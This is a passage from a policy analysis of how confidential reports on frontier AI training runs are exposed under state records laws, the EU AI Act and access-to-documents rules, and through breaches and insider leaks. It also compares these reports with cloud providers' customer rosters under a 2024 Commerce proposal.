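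New York's clause has a drafting error. *Section 1422 Reporting* (New York State Senate, 2026) exempts risk assessments filed under section 1421, but the duty to file them is in section 1422. The mistake probably came from adapting California's law, which puts this duty in the same section as its publication rules. A requester could argue that New York's exemption for these assessments covers nothing. A court would more likely correct the citation, because the legislature plainly meant to protect some document, but the state could avoid the argument by amending the section number.

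Illinois made a similar mistake. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* exempts employee reports "made under Section 30", but the whistleblower rules are in section 20, and section 30 is a general clause about other legal duties. The error could affect the developer as well as the employee, since someone reporting a dangerous training run might describe it in more detail than any official form requires.

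These exemptions also weaken once a report leaves the state. California and Illinois officials may send incident reports to the federal government after giving strong consideration to trade secrets and security. New York's office may send both incident reports and risk summaries to other governmental entities, and it may, but need not, consider trade secrets. New York also exempts the transmitted copies from its own records law, but it cannot change FOIA or another state's law. A federal agency that received a New York risk summary would need Exemption 4 or another federal exemption to withhold it.

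States could come to share safety reports routinely. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that they use an existing platform for financial regulators as a secure channel. This would reduce the risk of interception, but every state that kept a copy would still have to answer disclosure requests under its own law.

### Redactions and unredacted copies

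Developers may redact the documents they must publish where necessary to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the redacted text for five years. As in the federal bill, the permitted grounds don't include the wider class of confidential commercial information, so a developer that wants to redact a compute total may have to argue that it is a trade secret.

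The three state laws, unlike the July FRONTIER Act, don't require developers to routinely send the government unredacted copies, so state agencies will often have no confidential text to release, lose or defend in court. An attorney general investigating a violation might still demand unredacted copies.

Starting in 2028, an outside auditor in Illinois will see the unredacted documents. The developer may require the auditor to read them at the developer's premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying. Afterwards, the developer sends the state a redacted copy of the audit report. The exemption for unredacted reports and working papers is therefore mostly a precaution in case they reach an official another way.

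### Does registration reveal that a company has crossed 10^26?

New York and Illinois will each publish a list of registered developers, and a name on either list will reveal nearly as much as the cover page of a report that a company has crossed the threshold of 10^26 operations. *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026) includes in its definition a company that has trained a frontier model, or has started training one and intends to pass the threshold. A listed company may therefore not have reached the threshold yet, but it should at least have started a training run intended to reach it.

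The lists could also reveal when a company starts its first large training run. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without a current filing, and neither law has a grace period like the federal bill's 90 days to register. The revenue test is based on the previous calendar year, so a company normally starts to meet it on 1 January. If a new name appears in June, the likelier explanation is that the company has just started its first large run, though it might instead have opened a New York office, filed late, or joined a corporate group with enough revenue.

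Once a company is on the list, its later training runs do not change the list. The first lists will also reveal little, because they will include companies that crossed the threshold years ago alongside any that crossed it last month. New York has already opened registration and set a deadline of 1 January, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

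California has no list, but it requires large frontier developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risk, so a company that publishes its first one may have just started a large training run. This is weak evidence, because companies can also publish frameworks voluntarily. Start-ups with less than $500 million in revenue don't have to publish a framework and don't appear on either list, so they may go unnoticed until they release a frontier model and have to publish a transparency report.

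Developers' registration statements contain more information than the published lists. New York State Senate's *Section 1428 Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires the company's names and offices, three contacts and, as in the federal bill, the main recent owners of a privately held company. Illinois requires nearly the same. Both states leave contact details off the published list, but neither AI law exempts the statement from records requests, so the public may be able to learn who owns a private company more easily than it can obtain the company's risk assessments.

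Either state agency could make registration more like an event report by asking for the compute and dates of each run. This could be done without new legislation, because both laws let the agency decide what other information the statement must contain. New York's office may also create new reporting or publication requirements that promote safety and transparency.

The special exemptions would not automatically cover those answers, so the developer would have to rely on general records law. New York's law protects business information if disclosure would cause "substantial injury to the competitive position" of the company, a test close to the federal one that the Supreme Court abandoned in Argus Leader. Illinois protects the information only if the company claimed confidentiality when supplying it and disclosure threatens competitive harm. California would need a new law to collect such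 figures. An agency there could withhold them by invoking the state's trade-secret privilege or by showing that the public interest in secrecy clearly outweighs the public interest in disclosure. A compute total on a state form could therefore be harder to withhold than the same total in a federal agency's files, at least under Exemption 4's definition of "confidential".

### The European threshold report

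The EU's AI Act requires a report triggered by a specific event. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 operations in total. Article 52 requires the provider (the developer or whoever else puts the model on the market) to notify the European Commission without delay, and at the latest within two weeks after the model meets the condition or it becomes known that it will. This duty has applied since 2 August 2025.

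The second of those starting points makes the notice due earlier. According to the Act's preamble, large runs take considerable planning and developers allocate the computing power in advance, so they can know before training ends that a model will cross the threshold. A provider that has booked enough chips for a run of 2 × 10^26 operations could hardly justify waiting until the run passes 10^25. The notice may therefore reach the European Commission before training starts, when its commercial value is greatest.

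The notice must include the information needed to show that the model meets the condition. For a model above the threshold, a reasonable estimate of the compute might be enough. In 2024 BIS also wanted the location of the cluster, its security and the results of red-teaming, which Article 52 does not itself require.

A provider that wants to avoid the extra duties for models with systemic risk has to disclose more to the Commission. It can argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite the compute used to train it, but it would need to support this with evidence about the model's design or abilities. If the Commission rejects the argument, it still has more information about the model than an ordinary notice would have given it.

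### The list of models with systemic risk

The Commission must publish a list of general-purpose models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. The Act sets no date for the first edition. The Commission had apparently not published one by the end of 2025, and it is unclear whether it has since.

A published entry would normally show that a model had used, or was going to use, more than 10^25 operations, but the Commission can also designate a smaller model whose capabilities or impact it considers equivalent. A large model could be missing if its provider had persuaded the Commission that it posed no systemic risk.

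The European list would reveal more than the American ones in one way, because it names models and not just companies. Outsiders disagree about which Claude models used more than 10^26 operations, and New York's list could not settle that. The European list would show which individual models passed its threshold of 10^25 operations, though most leading models probably do.

The Act also does not specify whether the Commission should list a model before its release. Doing so could reveal the product months early. Providers can object to early listing because the duty to publish is subject to the protection of trade secrets and confidential business information. The Commission could reasonably wait until the provider announces the model.

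### What Article 78 protects

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act to respect the confidentiality of what they learn. It specifically protects trade secrets, confidential business information and source code. The protection is not limited to trade secrets, so a provider does not have to show that a planned training date is one.

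Authorities may request only the data they strictly need. They must protect it with adequate cybersecurity measures and delete it once they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for. Deletion limits what a later requester or an intruder can obtain. The federal laws discussed earlier contain no comparable general duty to delete.

Article 78 has exceptions for trade secrets that someone reveals while exercising freedom of expression or exposing wrongdoing. It also lets the Commission share confidential information with regulators outside the EU under an agreement that guarantees adequate secrecy. The article sets no criminal penalty, but EU officials have a separate duty of professional secrecy under the EU's founding treaties, which specifically includes information about businesses. A company harmed by an unlawful disclosure can sue the EU for damages.

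### Requests for EU documents

Article 78 alone does not settle whether a report stays confidential, because Regulation 1049/2001 gives the public a right of access to documents held by the EU's main institutions. Any EU citizen, and any person or company based in a member state, can apply. An American rival could therefore apply through its Irish subsidiary. The Commission normally has 15 working days to reply, and it must consult the company that supplied the document unless it is clear whether the document should be released.

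The Commission must refuse access if disclosure would undermine someone's commercial interests, unless there is an "overriding public interest in disclosure". It must first judge whether release would cause real harm, which the EU's courts require to be reasonably foreseeable and not merely hypothetical. American agencies have faced a similar question since 2016 under the foreseeable-harm standard. The Commission must then judge whether the public's interest outweighs the harm. Exemption 4 requires no such balancing. The test in Argus Leader is only whether the owner kept the information private and perhaps whether the government promised to do so.

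Two drug cases show how similarly the systems treat harm. Sarepta won in the Second Circuit by explaining how rivals would use its studies of a muscular dystrophy drug. PTC Therapeutics, which makes another muscular dystrophy drug, Translarna, wanted to keep an entire clinical study report on it secret, but the European Medicines Agency decided to release the report with some redactions. The EU's Court of Justice upheld that decision in 2020 because such reports are not generally presumed confidential and PTC had not shown specifically how releasing the remaining passages would harm it.

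In 2012 the Court of Justice held that the Commission may presume, without examining each page, that releasing documents from a merger investigation would harm the companies' commercial interests. The court relied partly on the strict rules about who can see a merger file. An AI developer would prefer a similar presumption, and Article 78 gives it a good basis for claiming one, especially before a model is on sale. But a threshold notice need not lead to an investigation, and no EU court appears to have decided whether a presumption covers such notices. Until one does, a developer would be wise to mark the sensitive figures when it files and explain how disclosing them would cause harm.

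The public-interest test is hard to satisfy. Patrick Breyer, a German politician, requested documents about iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded project that tested lie-detection technology for travellers at borders. In 2021 the EU's General Court made the funding agency reconsider part of its refusal. For the other documents, the court did not accept that public concern about the technology outweighed the developers' commercial interests. Breyer lost an appeal in 2023. A requester who wanted a training run's compute total would have to explain why the public needed that particular figure.

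Test results showing that a model on sale could help someone make a biological weapon would be a stronger case for an overriding public interest in disclosure, which a US court applying Exemption 4 could not consider. The Commission could still refuse to release details that threatened public security, because the regulation's security exception applies regardless of the public interest in disclosure.

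The regulation does not cover copies held by national governments. If the Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, shares a figure with a Swedish regulator, Swedish law governs a request for that figure made in Sweden. The regulator must normally consult the Commission before it decides, but it makes the decision itself. US state officials create much the same problem when they share an incident report with the federal government.

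### Compute figures in the code of practice

The Act separately requires providers to keep technical documentation on each general-purpose model, including the computing resources and time used to train it. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how to record this. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which does not include the documentation form, and Meta refused to sign. The Act's documentation duties still apply to companies that did not sign.

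The form asks for total compute to two significant figures and training time to one, in both calendar days and hardware days (the number of chips multiplied by the days they ran). The AI Office must request the completed form and give a reason, and Article 78 then applies. The code encourages providers to consider publishing some of the information but does not require them to.

Despite the rounding, the form reveals much more than a bare threshold notice. For example, a run of 2 × 10^26 operations on 100,000 H100 chips at 40% utilisation would last about 58 days and use 5.85 million hardware days, which the form would record as 6 million. Anyone who saw the entries for compute and hardware days, and knew that the chips worked in 16-bit format, could calculate that utilisation was between 35% and 44%. That range would be much wider if the compute total were an estimate with an overall error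 of 30%, the most the Commission's guidelines accept.

### One run under each set of rules

Suppose a company with $600 million in revenue last year decides on 1 February 2027 to train its first large model. Its staff will work on the model in California, New York and Illinois, and it plans to sell the model in Europe. Training starts on 1 March with the same chips and utilisation as above. The run passes 10^25 operations on 3 March and 10^26 on 30 March, then ends at 2 × 10^26 on 28 April. The company releases the model in September.

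| Rules | Who learns of the run, and when | What the public can obtain |
|---|---|---|
| US federal rules in force | No agency, unless the company volunteers the information | Nothing |
| BIS draft of 2024, had it taken effect | BIS, by 15 April | At most a heavily redacted report |
| California | No agency receives notice; a later risk summary could reveal the model | The company's first risk framework, then a transparency report in September |
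| New York | The financial regulator learns by 1 March that the company is a large frontier developer | The company's name on the list, perhaps its owners, then the framework and transparency report |
| Illinois | The emergency management agency learns the same, also by 1 March | The company's name on the list, perhaps its owners, then a transparency report |
| European Union | The Commission, by 15 February | The model's name once the Commission lists it; possibly redacted documents on request |

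The Commission would hear about the run first and learn the most about it, but the public would probably get its first official clue from New York or Illinois. Although neither state would have a compute figure, a new name on either state's list in March would suggest to rivals that the company had just started training, even if its European notice stayed secret. BIS would have heard only after the run had crossed 10^26, because the company made its decision two weeks after the January deadline and the next notice was not due until April.

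The lists would reveal more in combination if the company had instead planned and carried out a first run of only 5 × 10^25 operations. It would still have to notify the Commission, but it would not have to register in New York or Illinois. Rivals who later saw the model on the European list, but did not find the company on the American ones, could infer without requesting any documents that training had used between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. That range is nearly as narrow as the one Epoch AI gives its best-documented estimates. To draw this inference, rivals would have to be confident that the company met the states' revenue test and that the Commission had not designated the model for some other reason.

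## How could a report leak, and what would the damage be?

The exemptions and confidentiality laws discussed so far govern how officials respond to requests for a report. They do not stop a hacker from copying it or a determined official from leaking it. Several government agencies have lost confidential business filings in these ways, often through an ordinary email account or test file.

A leak would usually hurt a developer most before it released its model. The added risk from a report also depends on how well the developer, its suppliers and its cloud host already protect the same facts.

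### Filing the report

A thief can steal a report before the agency has formally received it. In 2016 a hacker broke into EDGAR, the system through which listed companies file documents with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Companies could send EDGAR a test file before the real one, and some put their actual, unpublished earnings in the test. According to the SEC (2019), the hacker copied these files and passed them to traders, who traded ahead of at least 157 earnings announcements between May and October and made at least $4.1 million. Fortune (2019) reports that the SEC disclosed the intrusion only in September 2017, when it realised that people might have traded on the data. Some of the defendants in the SEC's case settled in 2020, according to its *Three Traders Settle Fraud Charges in Edgar Hacking Case* (2020).

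An AI developer could make the same mistake by testing a reporting form with its real chip count, or by emailing a draft to an official to ask whether it was complete. The 2024 BIS draft made this more likely by having companies send their first notices by email, which leaves copies in at least two mailboxes.

Even a list of the people authorised to file can be sensitive. In November 2026 Thailand's securities regulator found that someone had broken into the system where companies name the staff who will submit documents for them. The intruder accessed personal data on 155 people at ten organisations, according to the Thai news site RYT9 (2026). A similar list for AI reports would show which companies expected to file, and a thief could use it to send those employees convincing fake requests for more information.

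### Where the agency keeps it

BIS belongs to the Commerce Department, which has already had email stolen by foreign spies. In May and June 2023, a hacking group linked to China got into mailboxes at 22 organisations, including Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo's. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) explains that the group had obtained a Microsoft signing key and used it to forge the digital tokens that show a user has logged in. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software let it work for government accounts too. Stronger passwords at the Commerce Department would not have helped, because the forged tokens let the hackers in without a password.

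The group had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The State Department noticed the breach because it had paid extra for detailed access logs and written its own alert. The Commerce Department learned of it a week later from Microsoft. The following year, BIS published its draft, which called for notices to be sent by email.

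Another regulator's email was exposed for longer. In April 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, told Congress that an intruder had read staff emails containing "highly sensitive information" about banks' financial condition (OCC, 2025). The intruder had used a service account, which is meant for software rather than a person, with administrator privileges. Microsoft hosted the mailboxes and a contractor managed them. Microsoft spotted the problem, according to the OCC's (2025) letter to bank chief executives.

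Hackers spied on more than 100 accounts at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a US bank regulator, for over a year, according to Bloomberg Law's *JPMorgan, BNY Limit Information Sharing With OCC After Hack* (2025). JPMorgan and BNY stopped sending the OCC information electronically. Finextra reports that the hackers took more than 150,000 emails and that banks feared extortion or targeted attacks. Many banks learned of the breach from the press, according to S&P Global. A source told Banking Dive that Citi made no change because it already did not send classified information by email.

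A breach can damage a reporting programme even if nobody uses the stolen data. Developers legally required to answer within 30 days could not stop answering, but they could insist on a different channel or answer as briefly as the law allowed.

Keeping different kinds of information in separate systems can limit a theft. In June 2026 intruders exploited a previously unknown flaw in accounting software at the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which US state insurance regulators work together, and found information there that let them into some of the NAIC's data storage. They took confidential credit ratings of private investments and later published stolen data online, according to the NAIC (2026). They did not get the analysis behind the ratings, or insurers' confidential capital figures, which were not in that storage. Even so, some rating firms stopped sending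 data, and the NAIC could not resume publishing all its own risk ratings until 17 August.

Separation helps less when the thief has an employee's password, because the thief can then open whatever the employee can. The Hacker News' *French Tax Data Theft Using Stolen Staff Passwords Went Undetected* (2026) describes a theft from the French tax authority that went unnoticed for seven weeks.

The European Commission, which receives notices of training runs under the AI Act, was also breached recently. According to The Brussels Times' *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on internal systems* (2026), the Commission detected an attack on 22 October 2026 that involved AI tools and disrupted several internal applications for about ten days. A month later, a spokesperson declined to confirm that the Commission had the attack under control. ABC News' *European Commission warns EU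 Academy users of data leak after AI-driven cyberattack* (2026) reports that the stolen data included names and email addresses from a website offering courses on EU policy. Euronews' *China-backed hackers suspected behind EU Commission cyberattack* (2026) reports that a state-backed group is suspected. None of these accounts mentions AI Act notices, but the Commission was still investigating the scale of the leak.

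### Old reports

The longer an agency keeps reports, the more a thief can take at once. In January 2024 an intruder got into the Chemical Security Assessment Tool, an online system run by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Its filings resembled reports of AI training runs that cross a threshold, because a company had to file if it held a listed chemical at or above a set quantity. Companies that CISA considered high-risk also submitted site security plans and assessments of their own weaknesses.

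CISA (2024) warned companies that the intrusion might have exposed anything they had submitted between June 2007 and July 2023. Those filings ranged in age from six months to more than 16 years. CISA had encrypted the data and found no sign that anyone had taken it.

A confidential notice to Congress was less reassuring, calling the system "antiquated" and conceding that CISA "cannot disprove access or exfiltration with a high degree of confidence". Investigators had also found copies of the encryption keys in the same system, though CISA believed the intruder could not have seen them. An AI developer in this position would not know whether to change its launch plans or move a cluster's security equipment, because the agency could not tell it whether the intruder had read its report.

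### Copies sent elsewhere

The public knows about that notice because a senator attached it to an open letter asking CISA for more answers (Grassley, 2025). The Department of Homeland Security had marked it "For Official Use Only" and sent it to several congressional committees. Its publication served the public but also shows how little control an agency has over a document once Congress has it. A committee that received a developer's test results might likewise decide that voters should see them.

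Other recipients add to the risk even if they never publish anything. If each system holding a report has a 2% chance of a breach each year, and breaches are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* systems is breached in a year is 1 − 0.98^*k*. That is 9.6% for five systems and about 33% for twenty. Twenty copies is plausible, because BIS carries out surveys for several other departments and the July FRONTIER Act would let any state attorney general opt in to receive assessments. The real chance could be lower than this estimate because many agencies use the same software, so their breaches are not fully independent. It could also be higher because a thief can choose the weakest system.

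Suing to stop the release of a report creates more copies that could leak. The developer has to explain to a judge how rivals would use the figures, and would probably ask the court to seal the explanation. The court may store the sealed file with an outside company. The Hacker News' *Thomson Reuters Court Software Breach May Have Exposed SSNs and Sealed Data* (2026) describes a theft of court files from one such company.

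### Insiders

Most technical defences do not stop someone whose job is to read the reports. The US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) collects suspicious activity reports, in which banks report possibly illegal transactions to the government. Natalie Mayflower Sours Edwards, a senior adviser at FinCEN, had authorised access to these reports. From about October 2017 until her arrest a year later, she passed many of them to a reporter, partly by photographing them and sending the pictures through an encrypted app. She had also saved thousands of sensitive files to a flash drive that FinCEN had given her, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York (*Former Senior FinCEN Employee Sentenced To Six Months In Prison*).

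The reporter's news organisation published about 12 articles based on the reports. The leak later led to the FinCEN Files, an international investigation published in 2020, as ICIJ's *FinCEN Files source sentenced to six months in prison* recounts. The reports covered suspicious transfers worth more than $2 trillion, according to OCCRP's *FinCEN Files Whistleblower Handed 6 Month Sentence* (2021). The source leaked them even though disclosing them was a felony.

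A threshold-crossing report would be easier to leak than a bank report. Its most valuable contents are a company's name, a date and the size of a run, which an official could remember and repeat without copying a file. Access logs would show that the official had opened the report, but they would also list everyone else who worked on it. Investigators might still find the source fairly quickly, because only a few companies would file reports and only a small staff would handle them.

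An official might also have a motive that penalties don't address. OCCRP calls Edwards a whistleblower, and an official who thought a developer was training a dangerous model might feel obliged to warn the public. Another official might want to impress a future employer or buy shares before a launch. Buying shares would be especially hard to detect because no information would have to leave the agency.

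### A rough estimate of the loss

A simple formula can show which precautions matter most:

expected loss per year = chance of a breach in a year × number of reports held × average loss per stolen report

Suppose, using invented figures, that ten developers each file a report every quarter, and that the agency has a 2% chance each year of a breach in which a thief takes everything. The theft of a new report would cost its developer $20 million, and this loss halves every six months as the information goes out of date. Leaving planned dates and exact chip counts out of the reports would reduce the loss from a new one to $8 million. The table assumes that the theft happens just after a new batch arrives.

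| How long the agency keeps reports | Reports held | Average loss per full report | Expected loss per year, full reports | Expected loss per year, fewer fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 400 | $1.7 million | $13.7 million | $5.5 million |
| 1 year | 40 | $12.8 million | $10.2 million | $4.1 million |
| 3 months | 10 | $20 million | $4.0 million | $1.6 million |

Keeping reports for one year instead of ten removes 90% of the reports but only a quarter of the expected loss, because most of the deleted reports were nearly worthless. To reduce the loss much further this way, the agency would have to delete reports within months, when it might still need them. Leaving out the two fields cuts the loss by 60%, however long the agency keeps the rest of each report.

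Deletion matters much more if some of the information stays useful. Suppose $2 million of the $20 million comes from details of how a site protects its model weights, and that these details never lose value. The expected loss is then $28.3 million a year if the agency keeps full reports for ten years and $10.8 million if it keeps them for one. This comparison probably overstates the benefit of deletion, since a developer's 40 reports over ten years would repeat many of the same details and a thief would need only one copy. But it suggests that an agency should delete what companies tell it about security soonest, the kind of information CISA had kept for years.

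The chance of a breach is the least certain input. The known cases are only those that somebody noticed and disclosed, and nobody has counted the comparable agencies that kept their filings safe. The State Department might have missed the 2023 theft without its extra logs, and CISA could not tell what its intruder had read. Past rates may also be a poor guide to future ones. ABC News reports that the EU's cyber security agency expects a publicly available AI hacking tool called ARTEX to make attacks more frequent and more successful.

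The loss per report is almost as hard to estimate. The EDGAR case is the only breach described here with an official dollar figure, because share trades leave records. The traders made about $26,000 per earnings announcement, far less than the $20 million assumed above. But that profit came from the people who traded against them, not from the companies whose filings they stole. A developer that lost sales to a rival's earlier launch might never know that a stolen report was the reason.

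### Who would gain from a stolen report?

Foreign governments are probably the most likely thieves. They have the skill and patience for an operation like the one against the Commerce Department, and American courts can rarely punish those responsible. They also have more uses for a report than a company does. A report that gives a cluster's location and describes its defences could help them plan to steal the model weights, which would be worth far more than the report. A full set of reports would let them compare every large American developer and could show which ones were short of chips.

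A government could also pass the commercial details to companies in its own country. The Cyber Safety Review Board notes that Google linked the group behind the 2023 email theft to a 2009 campaign against Google and dozens of other companies. The hackers in that campaign were after trade secrets, so the same group may both spy on officials and steal from businesses.

A rival developer in the United States would take a large legal risk by hiring a hacker or knowingly buying a stolen report. It would gain more safely if someone leaked the report to the press or if thieves published what they took, as the group that attacked the insurance regulators did. Every competitor could then read the figures at the same time, but they might not trust the figures. The same group claimed to have technology from five other systems at the regulators' association, and outside investigators found that it did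 not.

Securities traders would have less use for a training-run report than for an earnings report. The EDGAR traders knew that each company would soon publish the figures they had stolen and that its share price would probably react. Developers have no set date for publishing the details of a training run, and the cost of a run is unlikely to move the share price of a large company, which spends far more on computing overall. A report would be more useful to a trader if it showed that a listed developer was about to launch a model, had cancelled a run, or planned to rent an unexpectedly large number of chips from a listed cloud provider.

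Such trades might also be harder to catch. The SEC found its traders by analysing their trades and looking for what they had in common. Someone who traded once, before a single launch, would give investigators far fewer trades to analyse.

### Would the developer have leaked it anyway?

The information in a report usually exists elsewhere already. The developer's engineers know the dates and the number of chips. The cloud provider knows how many chip-hours its customer has booked, and suppliers may know where the cluster is. If the chance that at least one of them leaks the information is *q*, and the agency has an independent chance *p* of leaking it, then filing the report raises the total chance of a leak by *p* × (1 − *q*).

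If *q* is 10% and *p* is 2%, filing raises the total risk from 10% to 11.8%, so the agency is a minor concern. For a very secretive developer with a *q* of 1%, the risk almost triples, to about 3%, and most of it comes from the agency. These figures are invented too, and developers do not publish the information outsiders would need to estimate *q*.

Private companies have had serious breaches too. Before the EDGAR hacker broke into the SEC's system, he broke into the newswire services that companies use to distribute their announcements. Those thefts produced more than $100 million in trading profits, according to the SEC, about 25 times as much as the EDGAR files did. In 2021, the hackers behind the 2023 email theft got into the network of Microsoft, which hosts other companies' data. Microsoft had given an engineer from a newly acquired company access on a laptop that the hackers had already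 compromised. In January 2024, Microsoft disclosed that a different state-backed group had reached its source code and internal email.

When the agency and the developer depend on the same supplier, the second copy adds less risk than the formula implies. The stolen Microsoft key could open almost any mailbox on the company's email service, so a thief who used it to read a developer's notice at the Commerce Department could also have read the developer's mail if Microsoft hosted it.

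A thief who can get into a developer's systems would probably want the model weights and code before anything in a report. The agency's copies of reports are more useful to a thief who can't. They also come from many developers, and the thief would otherwise have to break into each company separately, including some with excellent security. A developer can choose its cloud provider and write security terms into the contract, but it has to send its report to whichever agency the law names.

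## Do threshold reports expose more trade secrets than customer rosters?

A threshold-crossing report exposes more of an AI developer's trade secrets than a customer roster does. A roster exposes more about the cloud provider's business and the personal details of far more people, most of whom have nothing to do with large AI models. Exposure also depends on who holds the file, since a report goes to a government agency while a roster normally stays with the provider.

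Threshold reports may expose more than customer rosters because each report describes a particular company's plans. A rival that sees the size and dates of a developer's next training run can estimate the developer's efficiency and prepare for its launch. From a roster, the rival would learn only that the developer rents servers, as most software companies do.

Rosters are arguably the greater concern because each one covers every customer, the provider keeps it up to date, and a single theft can expose all of it. A stolen roster also gives a competing cloud company a list of businesses to approach. Threshold reports cover only a few companies, and much of what they contain loses its value within months.

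### The January 2024 proposal

The US Commerce Department proposed requiring both kinds of record in a single rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The rule applied to American companies that sell "infrastructure as a service", which is rented computing on which customers run their own software. The duty to identify customers came from an order President Trump signed in January 2021 to counter foreign hackers who use American servers to hide. The duty to report AI training came from President Biden's Executive Order 14110.

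The text, which AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024) reproduces, would have created three sets of information:

| | Customer record | Training report | Annual certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Every foreign customer and foreign beneficial owner | A foreign customer whose use of the service results, or could result, in training a large model | The provider as a whole |
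| Identity details | Name, address, owners, payment details, email, phone, internet addresses and times of access | Nearly the same | Names of foreign resellers |
| Activity | Places from which the customer uses the service | Estimated operations, start and end dates, type of chip, security practices | Number of customers, a description of foreign customer bases, details of unverified accounts |
| Who holds it | The provider or its foreign reseller | Commerce, the provider and any reseller involved | Commerce and the provider |

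A beneficial owner is a person who owns at least 25% of a customer or exercises substantial control over it. Providers would have had to keep each customer record for at least two years after the account was closed or last used. They would also have had to protect the records, for example with encryption, and limit access to staff who needed it.

A training report would have been due within 15 days of the transaction, or of the provider learning about it. The security section also covered any incident in the previous four years in which someone gained unauthorised access to model weights or source code. A thief would therefore learn more about a customer from one training report than from the customer's roster entry, apart from any identity documents the provider had copied.

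The proposal set no compute threshold. Commerce planned to define a "large" model later, in separate technical rules. BSA (2024), a trade group for software companies, suggested using the threshold of 10^26 operations in Biden's order.

The training reports would also have had weaker legal protection than answers under the September 2024 draft. The January proposal was based on the president's emergency economic powers rather than the Defense Production Act, so section 705(d) of that act would not have covered the reports. Commerce would probably have had to rely mainly on Exemption 4 and the Trade Secrets Act to protect them.

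AGORA lists the rule as proposed, though its entry relies on a copy from March 2025. One of the rule's two halves has since lost its support, because the instruction to report foreign customers' training runs ended when Biden's order did. The instruction to identify those customers survives in Trump's 2021 order, which a notice in the Federal Register (2025) still lists among the measures taken to deal with the emergency.

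### What cloud companies and privacy groups objected to

Commerce received 522 comments, according to Akin Gump's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2024). The clearest trade-secret objection was to the training reports. SIIA (2024), which represents software and information companies, said that a provider normally sees only how much computing a customer uses and on what type of infrastructure. To fill in a report, the provider would have to ask for details that customers consider "extremely sensitive and confidential".

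The rule would therefore have exposed those details to the provider as well as to the government. Some of the largest cloud providers, including Google and Microsoft, also train AI models, so a developer that rented chips from one of them would have had to give its training dates and security practices to a competitor. SIIA expected many foreign customers to refuse or to move to providers outside the United States.

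The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), whose members are mostly small and medium-sized hosting and cloud businesses, argued that making resellers share their customers' details with suppliers would cause significant commercial harm. It called customer information a "highly guarded, valuable asset" of resellers. A reseller buys computing from a larger supplier and sells it on under its own contracts, so the supplier may not know who the final customers are. A supplier that had their details could try to sell to them directly.

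BSA objected to providers telling Commerce how many customers they had and where their foreign customers were. It argued that totals would do little to help find the individuals who carry out cyberattacks. These figures would reveal something about a provider's sales strategy, but much less than a list of customer names.

The privacy objections concerned the customer roster. The rule was about foreign customers, but a provider could not exempt Americans without first checking their nationality, so the Internet Infrastructure Coalition concluded that providers would have to verify everyone. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), a civil-liberties group, predicted that many providers would keep copies of passports or green cards to prove to auditors that they had checked. It warned that these records would put journalists and dissidents at particular risk and make providers attractive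 targets for hackers. *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024) adds that foreign governments might demand the records or impose similar rules to find their critics.

Commenters also wanted providers to keep less customer data. BSA proposed keeping customer records for at most 90 days after an account closed, instead of two years. Microsoft asked Commerce to remove "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements" (Friedman, 2024, *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers*).

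The Center for Democracy & Technology argued that the training-report rule would force cloud providers to break the Stored Communications Act. The act bars many providers from giving customer records to the government without a subpoena, court order or warrant, unless an exception such as consent or an emergency applies. Training reports would have required providers to hand over such records routinely. The group saw no such conflict in requiring providers to keep records in their own files. SIIA and BSA raised the same objection to the training reports.

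The act gives much less protection against commercial rivals. As BSA noted, providers may give people outside government records other than the content of communications. Any restriction on a provider selling its customer list would have to come from its contracts or other privacy laws.

### When is a customer list a trade secret?

A customer list can be a trade secret under US law, depending on how hard it is to compile and how well the company guards it. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets companies sue in federal court over stolen trade secrets. Information qualifies only if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because competitors don't know it and could not readily discover it by proper means. Most states use a similar test.

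Courts usually don't protect a customer list as a trade secret if a competitor could rebuild it from a trade directory. In Leo Silfen v. Cream (1972), New York's highest court refused to protect the identities of customers whom anyone in the trade could find. A California appeals court protected a roofing company's list in Morlife v. Perry (1997), where the company had spent time and money finding building managers who needed its services and had restricted access to its records. A list is also easier to protect if it includes prices, buying habits or contract end dates, which competitors can't get from a directory.

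A cloud provider's complete customer roster would probably qualify as a trade secret. Few outsiders could work out which small businesses use the provider, and the encryption and access limits in the January proposal would help show that the provider took reasonable measures to keep the roster secret. The names of its largest AI customers might not qualify, because cloud companies often announce such deals. A list of resellers might not qualify either if the resellers advertise the partnership.

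The trade secret in a customer roster belongs to the provider. A customer could not normally claim its presence on the roster as a trade secret, though a start-up might if its choice of supplier revealed an unannounced project. A training report can contain several of the developer's own secrets, such as its planned dates and its methods for protecting model weights.

Much of the harm from a stolen customer roster would come from exposed personal information, such as home addresses and passport copies, rather than trade secrets. This information has no commercial value to the customers, but its theft can do them lasting damage. Counting only trade secrets therefore understates the harm a stolen roster can do.

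### Why a provider's roster is normally outside FOIA

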